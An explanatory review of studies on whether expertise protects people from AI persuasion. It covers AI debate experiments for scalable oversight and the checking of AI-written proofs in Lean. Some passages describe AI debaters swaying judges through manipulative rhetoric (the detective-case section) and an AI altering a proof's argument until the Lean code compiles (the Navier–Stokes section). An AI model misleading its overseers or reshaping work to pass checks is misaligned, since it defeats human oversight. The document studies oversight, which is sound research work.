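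A quiz with known answers gives a cleaner test. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues compared an AI with people paid to persuade quiz takers. Some persuaders argued for right answers and others for wrong ones, and the AI was more persuasive in both cases. The main comparison is between AI and human persuaders, but the same design could show whether education helps, by comparing how often better- and less-educated quiz takers accept the AI's arguments for right answers and for wrong ones.

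### Knowledge and the effect of a warning

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that people's knowledge of a topic did not change the effect of warning them that an AI is biased. This does not show that knowledgeable people were just as easy to persuade.

Suppose that, without a warning, an AI moves people who know little about a topic by 12 points and people who know a lot by 6. If a warning reduces both figures by 4 points, to 8 and 2, a test of whether the warning's effect depends on knowledge will find no difference. Yet knowledge reduces persuasion in both cases, by half without the warning and by three quarters with it.

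If the AI instead moved both groups by 9 points without the warning and by 5 with it, knowledge would offer no protection, and the test would again find nothing. The result is therefore equally compatible with strong protection and with none. It does suggest that the benefit of a warning is not limited to either experts or novices. Finding out whether knowledge protects people would require comparing how far the two groups moved when both received the warning or neither did.

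### Familiarity with AI

The evidence is mixed on whether people who know how language models work can resist their persuasion even on topics they know nothing about.

In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, familiarity with language models had almost no relationship with persuasion. The estimate for steered conversations was 0.94, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.27, so familiarity could plausibly have made people considerably harder or easier to persuade. The researchers suggest that simply being aware of these tools does not protect people against them. The result is consistent with that, but the interval is too wide to establish it.

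Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had American Democrats and Republicans discuss political choices with a language model that was either neutral or biased toward one side. People who knew more about AI were influenced slightly less, but the correlation was weak. In an experiment on genetically modified food, by contrast, people who knew more about AI changed their attitudes more.

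These results need not contradict each other. A person who knows AI well may be quicker to suspect bias in a political conversation and also more willing to believe a chatbot on a scientific question, which is a weakness only if the chatbot is wrong.

The relationship may also not be linear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify a military target with advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most.

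The other studies could miss this pattern, because most tests of moderators look for a steady rise or fall. If reliance on AI rises as people go from no knowledge to a little, then falls as they learn more, a straight line through the data can be almost flat. The estimate of 0.94 for familiarity could then be an average of people who became too trusting after a little experience and others who became careful after more. A short course on AI could also, in principle, leave someone worse off if it takes them only as far as the overconfident stage.

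In studies of adversarial explanations, which are written to win trust for an AI's wrong answer, the comparison to make is how much less each group trusts them than sound explanations for right answers. Here is an invented example, with trust measured from 0 to 100:

| | Sound explanation | Misleading explanation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar with AI | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar with AI | 80 | 70 | 10 |

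The people familiar with AI trust the misleading explanation 15 points less than the others do, but they also trust the sound one 20 points less. Their trust drops only half as much as the others' when the explanation is misleading rather than sound, so they are more suspicious but less able to tell the two apart.

### How large a difference these experiments could detect

The US election experiment by Lin and colleagues shows that finding no significant interaction is weak evidence that two groups are equally easy to persuade.

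Let s be the standard error of the AI's average effect in the whole sample. Suppose that a share p of the participants are educated and that their answers are as noisy as other people's. The effect among the educated then has a standard error of s ÷ √p, and the effect among the rest has a standard error of s ÷ √(1 − p). The standard error of the difference between the two effects is

s ÷ √[p(1 − p)].

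This is smallest, at 2s, when the groups are equal in size, and rises to 3.3s if only one participant in ten belongs to the knowledgeable group.

In the US experiment, which had 2,306 participants, the AI's average effect was 2.9 points, with a standard error of 0.44. If half the participants were more educated and half less, the difference in effect between the two groups would have a standard error of 0.88 points. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level only if the true difference were at least 2.8 times that standard error, or about 2.5 points. The effect would have to be about 4.1 points among less educated participants and 1.6 among more educated ones.

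The table extends this calculation to the other two countries. It gives the chance of a significant result if the better-educated half of participants really moved less than the other half by the proportion shown.

| | Average effect | Standard error | Moved a quarter less | Moved a third less | Moved half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | 0.44 | 15% | 26% | 59% |
| Canada | 10.0 | 1.29 | 20% | 35% | 74% |
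| Poland | 9.9 | 1.66 | 14% | 22% | 51% |

If education reduced persuasion by a quarter, an effect large enough to matter, each of these experiments would have at most a 20% chance of detecting it. The US experiment would have needed about 20,700 participants for an 80% chance.

These figures assume that researchers put everyone in the right group. A short quiz will misclassify some people, and so will a question about years of schooling if what matters is how much they learned. If one person in five ends up in the wrong half, the observed difference shrinks to 60% of the true one. In the US experiment, the chance of detecting a halved effect would then fall from 59% to 26%. Correcting for tests of several moderators lowers that chance further.

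Whether the data support a claim of equal susceptibility depends on which differences the confidence interval rules out. If the US experiment had found the same effect in both halves, the interval for the difference would still have run from about −1.7 to +1.7 points, so the true effects could have been 3.7 points in one half and 2.0 in the other.

Aldahoul and colleagues took this approach to their main question, deciding in advance that an odds ratio below about 1.56 would be too small to matter for unsteered models. The interval they found, from 0.82 to 1.17, lies entirely below that threshold, which is good evidence that the unsteered models had little immediate effect. Their intervals for political interest and AI familiarity in steered conversations rule out much less. They had registered a maximum of 2,000 participants but sensibly stopped at about 1,500, because by then more data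 had almost no chance of showing that unsteered models persuade people. Stopping early left fewer participants for the tests of moderators.

Hackenburg and colleagues' dataset should be large enough to show whether education or political knowledge reduces persuasion by a quarter, but that result would only measure resistance to arguments in general. A test of selective resistance has to compare the gap between the effects of true and false arguments among more and less educated people. If each participant hears only one argument and the four groups are the same size, the standard error of that comparison is 4s. In an experiment like the American one, this would be 1.8 points, and the gap would have to be about 4.9 points wider among educated people for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

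An experiment would need far fewer participants if each one heard several arguments, some true and some false. Researchers could then compare each person's responses with one another, which removes the noise from some people being easier to persuade than others. Aldahoul and colleagues had each participant consider four topics and varied which side the AI argued. A similar experiment could vary whether the AI was right.

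## Expert and lay judges in AI debate experiments

Unlike most experiments on political persuasion, debate experiments always compare right arguments with wrong ones. They do so because they grew out of research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between two AI systems as one solution. Debate experiments are a good way to measure selective resistance, although almost none of the human judges have been experts.

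### One question judged in two ways

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human decisions about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One question was about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The second was that it paid for exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights were not viable. The researchers counted the first statement as true.

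In each debate, the judge first chose one of two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 then defended one statement each, in three rounds of up to 100 words per turn. They wrote simultaneously, so neither could answer the other until the next round. In one debate, a debater pointed out that Concorde, a British-French airliner, began commercial service in 1976, and that the US had banned civil supersonic flight over its territory in 1973. The other argued that a country can't ban something that "doesn't functionally exist". After the third round, the judge chose a statement and rated their confidence again.

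In consultancy, the judge questioned a single copy of the model, which defended whichever statement the researchers had assigned. A consultant defending the research statement could leave out Concorde, and a judge who had never heard of the aircraft wouldn't know to ask about it. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to mention it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* explains that a critic can focus the disagreement on one part of a large problem, which is easier for the judge to check than the whole. Here the judge only has to decide whether a supersonic airliner carried passengers, rather than understand a decade of aviation policy.

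An aviation historian would know that from memory, but might also notice that the ban came three years before Concorde's first commercial service and wonder what "existing market" it held back. No domain experts had verified the statements, so an expert might have had a better reason for choosing the "wrong" one than a lay judge had for choosing the "right" one.

### Missing information and missing competence

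Early experiments gave debaters more information than judges by letting only the debaters read a text in full. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about such a text. Replacing weak AI debaters with skilled humans made the judges more accurate, but replacing weak AI consultants with skilled humans made them less accurate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also withheld information from judges, but used language models as debaters. Their human judges were up to 88% accurate.

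Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), used weaker language models as judges and included tasks where no text was hidden from the judge. Debate worked better than asking the judge directly on some tasks but not others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

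Khan and colleagues call the models with the information "experts" and those without it "non-experts". This differs from the expertise of a surgeon or lawyer. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a landlord may raise the rent. If the judge only lacks the lease, one debater can quote the relevant clause, and the judge can read it as well as anyone. A judge who has the lease but doesn't know how courts interpret the clause needs the debaters to explain the law, and still has to decide whose explanation to believe.

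Hiding a text also removes most of the advantage a judge would get from training. A professor of literature who hasn't read the story is in much the same position as anyone else who hasn't. These experiments show that an opponent can reveal hidden evidence, but they give little indication of whether a trained judge would use that evidence better than a lay judge.

Researchers at New York University tried to study judges who lack competence in a subject by asking people who couldn't program to judge debates about computer code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots with five judges, each pilot covering 10 debates and 10 consultancies. The researchers wanted a task on which a dishonest consultant would often fool the judges, because otherwise there would be no gap in competence for debate to close. Ten consultancies are too few to measure how often judges are fooled, since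 judges who got five right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 19% to 81%. The pilots also didn't include programmers as judges, a comparison that would have shown how much competence matters.

### COVID-19 claims and prior beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges by their existing beliefs about COVID-19, recruiting 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks filter aerosols less well than surgical ones. The language model GPT-4o acted as debater or consultant. It could cite reference sources, and the judges could question it. Consultants argued for the right answer about half the time.

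| Judges | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were only two to four points more accurate than sceptics beforehand. A correct general view is little help with specific questions, since someone can believe that masks work without knowing how two kinds of mask compare.

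Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most, with accuracy 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, compared with 4.7 points higher for sceptics. Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups. The advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it 61% of the time and sceptics 39%. Mainstream judges may have been more willing to trust an adviser that cited scientific sources, which would be a weakness only when the adviser was wrong. But the evidence that debate's advantage differed between the groups was inconclusive in a model that accounted for each person judging several claims.

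### How an opponent helps

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 judges. Among 80 judges who used consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. The comparison slightly overstates debate's advantage, because the debate group started well below 50% and so had more mistakes to correct.

Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. In the pooled data from all 324 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 16) is smaller than the published gain of 16 points, but it is based on more people.

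Readers can also use both experiments' published figures to calculate how often judges gave up right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones.

| Experiment | Method | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 15% | 45% |
| Carro and colleagues, pooled | Consultancy | 44% | 41% |
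| Carro and colleagues, pooled | Debate | 16% | 35% |

Debate did better than consultancy because judges kept right answers that a lone consultant would have talked them out of. It did not correct more mistakes than consultancy in either experiment. An opposing debater seems to help people mainly by giving them a reason to keep an answer that is already right.

Experts start with more right answers, so they have more to lose and less to correct. Let p be a judge's accuracy before the debate, L the share of right answers given up and C the share of wrong answers corrected. Then

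accuracy after the debate = p(1 − L) + (1 − p)C,

which is higher than p only if p is below C ÷ (C + L). With the debate rates in the table, this break-even point is 75% for the COVID-19 claims and 69% for the science questions. An expert who began at 90% and changed answers as readily as these lay judges would fall to about 80%.

Experts would probably give up a smaller share of their right answers than lay judges. On a two-choice question, many of a lay judge's right answers are lucky guesses, which people have little reason to defend, while an expert's right answers more often rest on knowledge. Even so, an expert who starts at 90% accuracy gains from debate only if the rate of correcting wrong answers is more than nine times the rate of giving up right ones. For the lay judges, it was two or three times. So debate may not help experts, even though it helped lay judges.

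### Juries and weighted voting

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They took people who had already answered separately and put those who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Under majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Under weighted voting, which gives confident judges more influence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

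These gains of 19 points are larger than those of individuals partly because of how voting works. If three judges are independent and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

When individual accuracy is near 50%, each one-point rise in it raises the accuracy of a majority vote by 1.5 points. The 216 people in the groups improved by 13 points individually, so the formula predicts a gain of about 19.5 points for majority voting, close to the observed gain of 19.4. The juries therefore didn't need any special ability to judge debates, because voting amplified their members' individual gains from debate.

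Voting also amplifies errors when judges are wrong more often than right. If three independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 35% of the time. If three independent experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But if the experts all learned the same mistaken rule in training, they would make the same errors, and a vote would be no better than one expert's opinion.

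Weighted voting beat majority voting by two groups out of 72, which is far too small a difference to show that votes should be weighted by confidence. Weighting works only if confident judges are more often right. They were in this experiment, where judges with at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 74% of the time. In the detective cases described below, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, so giving them extra votes would probably not have helped.

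Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% after groups read a debate and talked for 3 to 10 minutes. In panels of AI judges that were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The rates were 25.8% and 17.7% for a lone dissenter in a panel of three, and 16.5% and 8.6% for judges in the minority in a panel of seven. The pattern reversed in seven-judge panels that mixed different models and personas, where correct minorities switched 11.1% of the time and incorrect ones 27.8%.

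This result is a reason to worry about panels whose members think alike, but it may not apply to people. The researchers created the AI judges' disagreements by instructing some of them to hold a false general belief, and those judges may just have followed their instructions more firmly. A panel of specialists from one department could have the same problem, but the human groups in this experiment were not specialists and showed no such pattern overall.

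### Rhetoric in detective cases

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater could win through style. Each of 369 judges read one debate between an AI that accused the culprit in a short detective story and an AI that accused an innocent suspect. The judges never saw the story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a common weakness in human judgement. They made the arguments longer, added jargon, used logical fallacies or kept returning to facts from the opening statement. They applied each technique sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the other side.

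The techniques shifted verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In the fitted model, people chose the first speaker 69% of the time when that speaker used the technique and 52% when the opponent did. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant.

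The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of randomly chosen rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the manipulated side and none away from it. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the new wording. In a real debate, it could point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. The experiment shows that judges often fail to filter out rhetoric by themselves, but it is weaker evidence about debates in which an opponent can expose it.

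Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference could equally come from differences between the stories. Accuracy in the four stories ranged from 29% to 72% among judges who explained their verdicts. To separate the effect of order from that of difficulty, the researchers would have to run each story in both orders.

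### Whether puzzle fans and debaters are experts

Liu and colleagues asked the judges how much experience they had judging and taking part in debates, and how familiar they were with detective stories and puzzles and with the technique used in their debate. None of these reliably improved accuracy or protected against the rhetoric. Judges who were very familiar with mysteries were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity.

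That last difference was barely significant and was one of several comparisons, so it is not good evidence that reading mysteries makes people worse judges. The lack of protection is also less certain than it sounds. Each step up a seven-point scale of familiarity with the technique multiplied the odds of siding with the manipulated side by 1.00, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.14. Over the six steps from bottom to top, that interval widens to 0.43 to 2.2, so knowing a technique could more than halve the odds of falling for it or more than double them.

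None of the four measures is domain expertise in the usual sense. A mystery fan knows how authors hide culprits, which is different from knowing how thefts happen. Investigators would be the closest real experts, since they might know which physical traces to take seriously. In the story of a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Many of those 16 fixed on a colonel's large pockets and overlooked heel marks in the carpet. But relying on physical evidence gave no such advantage in the story about a missing quarterback, so even a good investigator's habit might help only in some cases.

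Debating experience is closer to expertise in argument, which should in principle help on any topic. But it was again self-rated, and in the one-to-one puzzle conversations studied by Jones and colleagues, self-rated study of a subject was also a poor guide to how well people resisted persuasion. Formal training in weighing arguments may not be enough either. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that even trained court judges are prone to anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first information they receive.

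People who correctly identified the manipulated side afterwards had chosen it less often than everyone else (48% of the time compared with 63%), but they were no more accurate about the culprit. Noticing the rhetoric may have helped them resist it, or, because they answered after giving their verdict, they may simply have called the side they rejected the biased one.

### Stronger priors can correct or entrench

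A domain expert usually comes to a debate with a firmer opinion than a lay judge, which can be reasonable. Suppose an expert is 95% sure of an answer, a lay judge is 50% sure of it, and the arguments favour the opposite answer by four to one. By Bayes' rule, the expert's odds should fall from 19:1 to 19:4, or about 83%, which is still high enough to keep the original answer, while the lay judge should drop to 20% and switch. If the arguments are misleading, the expert's prior knowledge has prevented a mistake.

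Holding firm in this way is harmful if the expert is overconfident. An expert who is right only 70% of the time when feeling 95% sure should start from odds of 7:3. The same arguments would then reduce the probability that the expert is right to 37%, so the expert should switch. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, makes the problem worse because it also leads the expert to underrate the arguments.

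Rahman and colleagues' results show how this might look, though their judges were lay people. In debates, people who began with low confidence corrected 62% of their wrong answers and gave up 12% of their right ones. People who began with at least 70% confidence corrected only 33% of their wrong answers and gave up a similar share of their right ones, 13%. The low-confidence group may have included as few as 30 sessions, so the comparison is uncertain. Carro and colleagues also found somewhat larger gains among less confident judges, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

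Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied judges who already know an AI's answer and know that it is usually right. In their first study, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person had four questions, and the model's own answer was right on three of them. Half the participants first read an AI-written case for each of the two possible answers, much like a one-round debate.

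Reading both cases made no clear difference to people's overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong and less inclined to move toward its answer in general. This somewhat supports the hope that debate corrects a strong prior, although the researchers had not planned the analysis of the model's wrong answers.

The second study gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Their confidence in the AI's answer rose during the research even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the conclusion more when they found support for any of the claims accompanying it. In one Lojban question, for example, both possible translations began with the same words. Confirming that the AI had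 translated those words correctly would not help someone choose between the two options, but it might still reassure them.

Half the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions did not improve accuracy, which averaged 73% with them and 74% without. Another ten people did the research without any AI and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than anyone who saw the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. This pattern is consistent with the AI's answers pulling everyone toward the AI's own accuracy of 75%, including people who could have done better alone. With only ten people in the group, this is only a hypothesis to test on specialists.

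This second study also comes closest to comparing experts with lay people. The researchers recorded whether participants had medical, legal or constructed-language experience, and none of these significantly affected the probability they gave to the right answer. But the analysis measured the effect of each kind of experience across all 48 questions, including those on other subjects. If medical experience helped only on surgery questions, and these made up a quarter of the total, the other three quarters would dilute the benefit. Participants were also researching a single AI answer, not judging a debate.

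### An experiment with expert and lay judges

None of these studies compared domain experts with lay people in the same judging role on questions from the experts' field, and no other published debate experiment appears to have done so. This is surprising because Irving and Askell warned in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that people may differ greatly in how well they answer such questions, and that only experiments could settle many of the uncertainties.

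A good test would have surgeons, contract lawyers and people with neither kind of training judge debates and consultancies about both surgery and contract law. The surgeons would be experts on half the questions and educated lay people on the rest. If they resisted wrong arguments better than the untrained group only on surgery questions, the cause would probably be their domain expertise. If they did so on both subjects, the cause could be their general education, confidence or caution.

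As in other tests of protection, judges should answer before seeing any argument, consultants should be wrong half the time, and the questions should be new to the experts. A separate panel of specialists would need to agree on the correct answers, to avoid the problem with the supersonic ban. Debaters should be able to respond to what their opponents actually say. Some judges should answer twice without seeing an argument, to measure how often people change their minds anyway.

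The main results would be how often each group gives up right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones. If lay judges gave up 20% of their right answers after a debate and surgeons gave up 10%, an experiment would need about 200 right first answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Getting that many would take about 28 surgeons if 60% of first answers are right and each person judges 12 debates in a field. The number of surgeons might have to double because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, but the study would still be manageable.

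Comparing debate with consultancy would also show whether an opponent can replace expertise. If surgeons did much better than lay people with a lone consultant but only slightly better in debates, the opponent would be supplying most of the criticism that surgeons would otherwise have to think of themselves. An organisation could then use lay judges for many debates and save its specialists for other work. If the surgeons' lead were larger in debates, the opponent's objections would probably be too technical for lay judges to assess, and debate would need expert judges to work.

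## Checking an argument the expert could not have produced

An opposing debater can show an expert where to look, but the expert still has to decide which side is right. An organisation that relies on this decision, even when no expert could have come up with the AI's argument, is assuming that:

- checking an argument is easier than producing it;
- an expert who reads the argument can recognise a step that fails;
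- this stays true when the AI is more able than the expert;
- errors that the expert misses come to light later.

These assumptions are easiest to test in mathematics, because AI systems settled several famous open problems there in 2026 and people could determine whether the arguments were correct.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Confirming that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes a minute, but finding those two factors starting from 8,051 usually takes much longer. If every argument were like this, experts could check work far beyond what they could produce themselves.

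One example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was about maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, the map is reversible, so no two points can land in the same place. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map, found with the AI model Claude Fable, for which this is false.

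Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) gives the formulas for the map. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can multiply fractions can check the three points, and the determinant takes only a brief calculation. Finding the map was much harder, because about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant had to cancel at once and each polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to choose. Tao therefore thought a brute-force search very unlikely to succeed. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the day of the announcement, independently checks the counterexample by computer.

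A claim that something exists is often quick to check, because one example proves it. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many cases, that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on one line. Checking zeros one at a time could never prove it, though a single zero off the line would have refuted it. The proof that Alpöge released in November 2026 is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months.

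Mathematicians didn't have to read the proof to check it. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. One took less than 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Checking the proof was far easier than producing it, but only for a computer. The communities still looked forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas.

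The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can answer certain yes-or-no questions, had both kinds of check. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gave two reasons for believing it: it had a Lean certificate, and human experts had gone over it and understood it. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, had not yet understood the proof personally. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, organise the proof around four main steps, connect each to earlier research, and accept weaker numerical bounds to make the ideas clearer. They used publicly available AI models while trying to understand it.

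This kind of understanding takes time, and AI can now produce arguments faster than people can absorb them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers. Its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). If a specialist needed one working week to check each paper by reading it, checking would take over ten times as long as producing the results, and the whole set would take one person about 15 years.

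In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release "industrial pollution". They argue that people come to believe a theorem by criticising, reusing and absorbing it, and that a flood of papers uses up the attention this requires. Their argument is strong for papers without a computer-checked proof, where readers' attention is the main protection against error. It is weaker for papers with one, because a computer can check the steps with little human attention. Mathematicians still need to read those papers to learn anything from them beyond the fact that the theorem is true.

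### What a proof checker leaves to people

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This check establishes that the steps prove the statement in the code, but people still have to make sure that statement is the one they meant.

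Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement and people would look for the cause of the failure. A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code covered only values of n that are multiples of four, a proof would compile but establish only a case that Fermat settled in the seventeenth century.

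OpenAI's release had a similar gap, although OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code covered every paper's main theorem. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily believe that the check covered the conjecture.

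A statement is harder to check when it needs more new definitions. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Volunteers put it in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. By contrast, the statement of a theorem classifying the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The best evidence that these definitions were right was that the proof worked. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

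A reader of the code therefore needs domain expertise for a different task, which is checking the definitions. Someone who could never have found the proof can still notice that the code counts zero as a natural number, or that a definition leaves out one of the groups. In principle, they can do this without judging whether the argument is persuasive. The AI's arguments can't make a wrong definition right, though they might still persuade a reader to overlook the mistake.

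A certificate also doesn't cover the prose that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until it compiles. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem in the code is still proved, but a mathematician who studies the written version may be learning from an argument that no computer has checked.

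Most people also have to take the checking on trust. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, writing on Proofs and Prompts, calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That is fair, but this authority is unusually easy to test, because anyone with a large enough computer can run the check again. The checkers can still be wrong. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's core checker and others in 2026, as AI became good at finding them. In response, Lean's developers encouraged more independent checkers and built some with their own formal proofs of correctness. Two of these accepted the Riemann proof.

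### Whether experts recognise a failed step

Before computers could check long proofs, mathematics relied on experts to find errors. The original proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete fills about 15,000 pages, written by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean version, which dozens of AI agents had written in 24 days under its staff's direction. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as errors in tables or missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record that the team had to resolve. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, takes a different route to this theorem.

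The theorem survived, and 34 noteworthy problems in 15,000 pages is about one in every 440 pages. That is a good record for human reviewers, but it doesn't show what share of errors they catch, because only the errors that remained are on record. Referees caught about 90% if they had already removed 300 serious mistakes from the drafts, but less than a quarter if they had removed 10.

The authors were also writing for their colleagues. AI-written proofs can be much harder to follow. Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse* what happened when the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years toward proving the unique games conjecture, started reading the proof of it in OpenAI's release. She found much of it unclear and compared it to the writing of someone on psychedelics. But the proof had a Lean certificate, so her difficulty was not a sign that it was wrong.

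An expert without a certificate would have good reason to distrust an argument they could not have produced. People often have to judge an argument partly by how clear it is, and clarity is a poor guide if an AI can write a clear argument for a false claim and a baffling one for a true claim. Readers then become worse at telling true claims from false ones, however strict they are about accepting arguments.

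### Diagnosis, policy and research

A policy memo can read well even when it leaves out a necessary case, whereas a Lean proof with that flaw doesn't compile. Suppose an AI argues that a town should close its main street to cars and cites twelve towns where shop sales rose after they did so. A planner can confirm all twelve figures and still not know whether the AI omitted towns where sales fell, whether the twelve resemble this one, or how many lost bus journeys a livelier street is worth. No procedure settles these questions the way arithmetic settled the Jacobian counterexample.

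Diagnosis is somewhere in between. A biopsy or blood culture can sometimes confirm a disease almost as decisively as a calculation. But doctors often have to choose a treatment before the result arrives, or for a condition that has no such test. The claim that no other disease explains the symptoms better is also, again, a claim about many cases.

Even specialists evaluating the same research often disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for research ideas that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to propose. They compared its ideas with those chosen by two language models and with random combinations of concepts. An automated pipeline then ran small experiments on each idea and wrote a report. The researchers recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise to choose the better of two reports,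 with five people judging each of ten pairs. Two specialists judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time.

If one report in each pair really was better, and each specialist independently had the same chance p of choosing it, two of them would agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.58,

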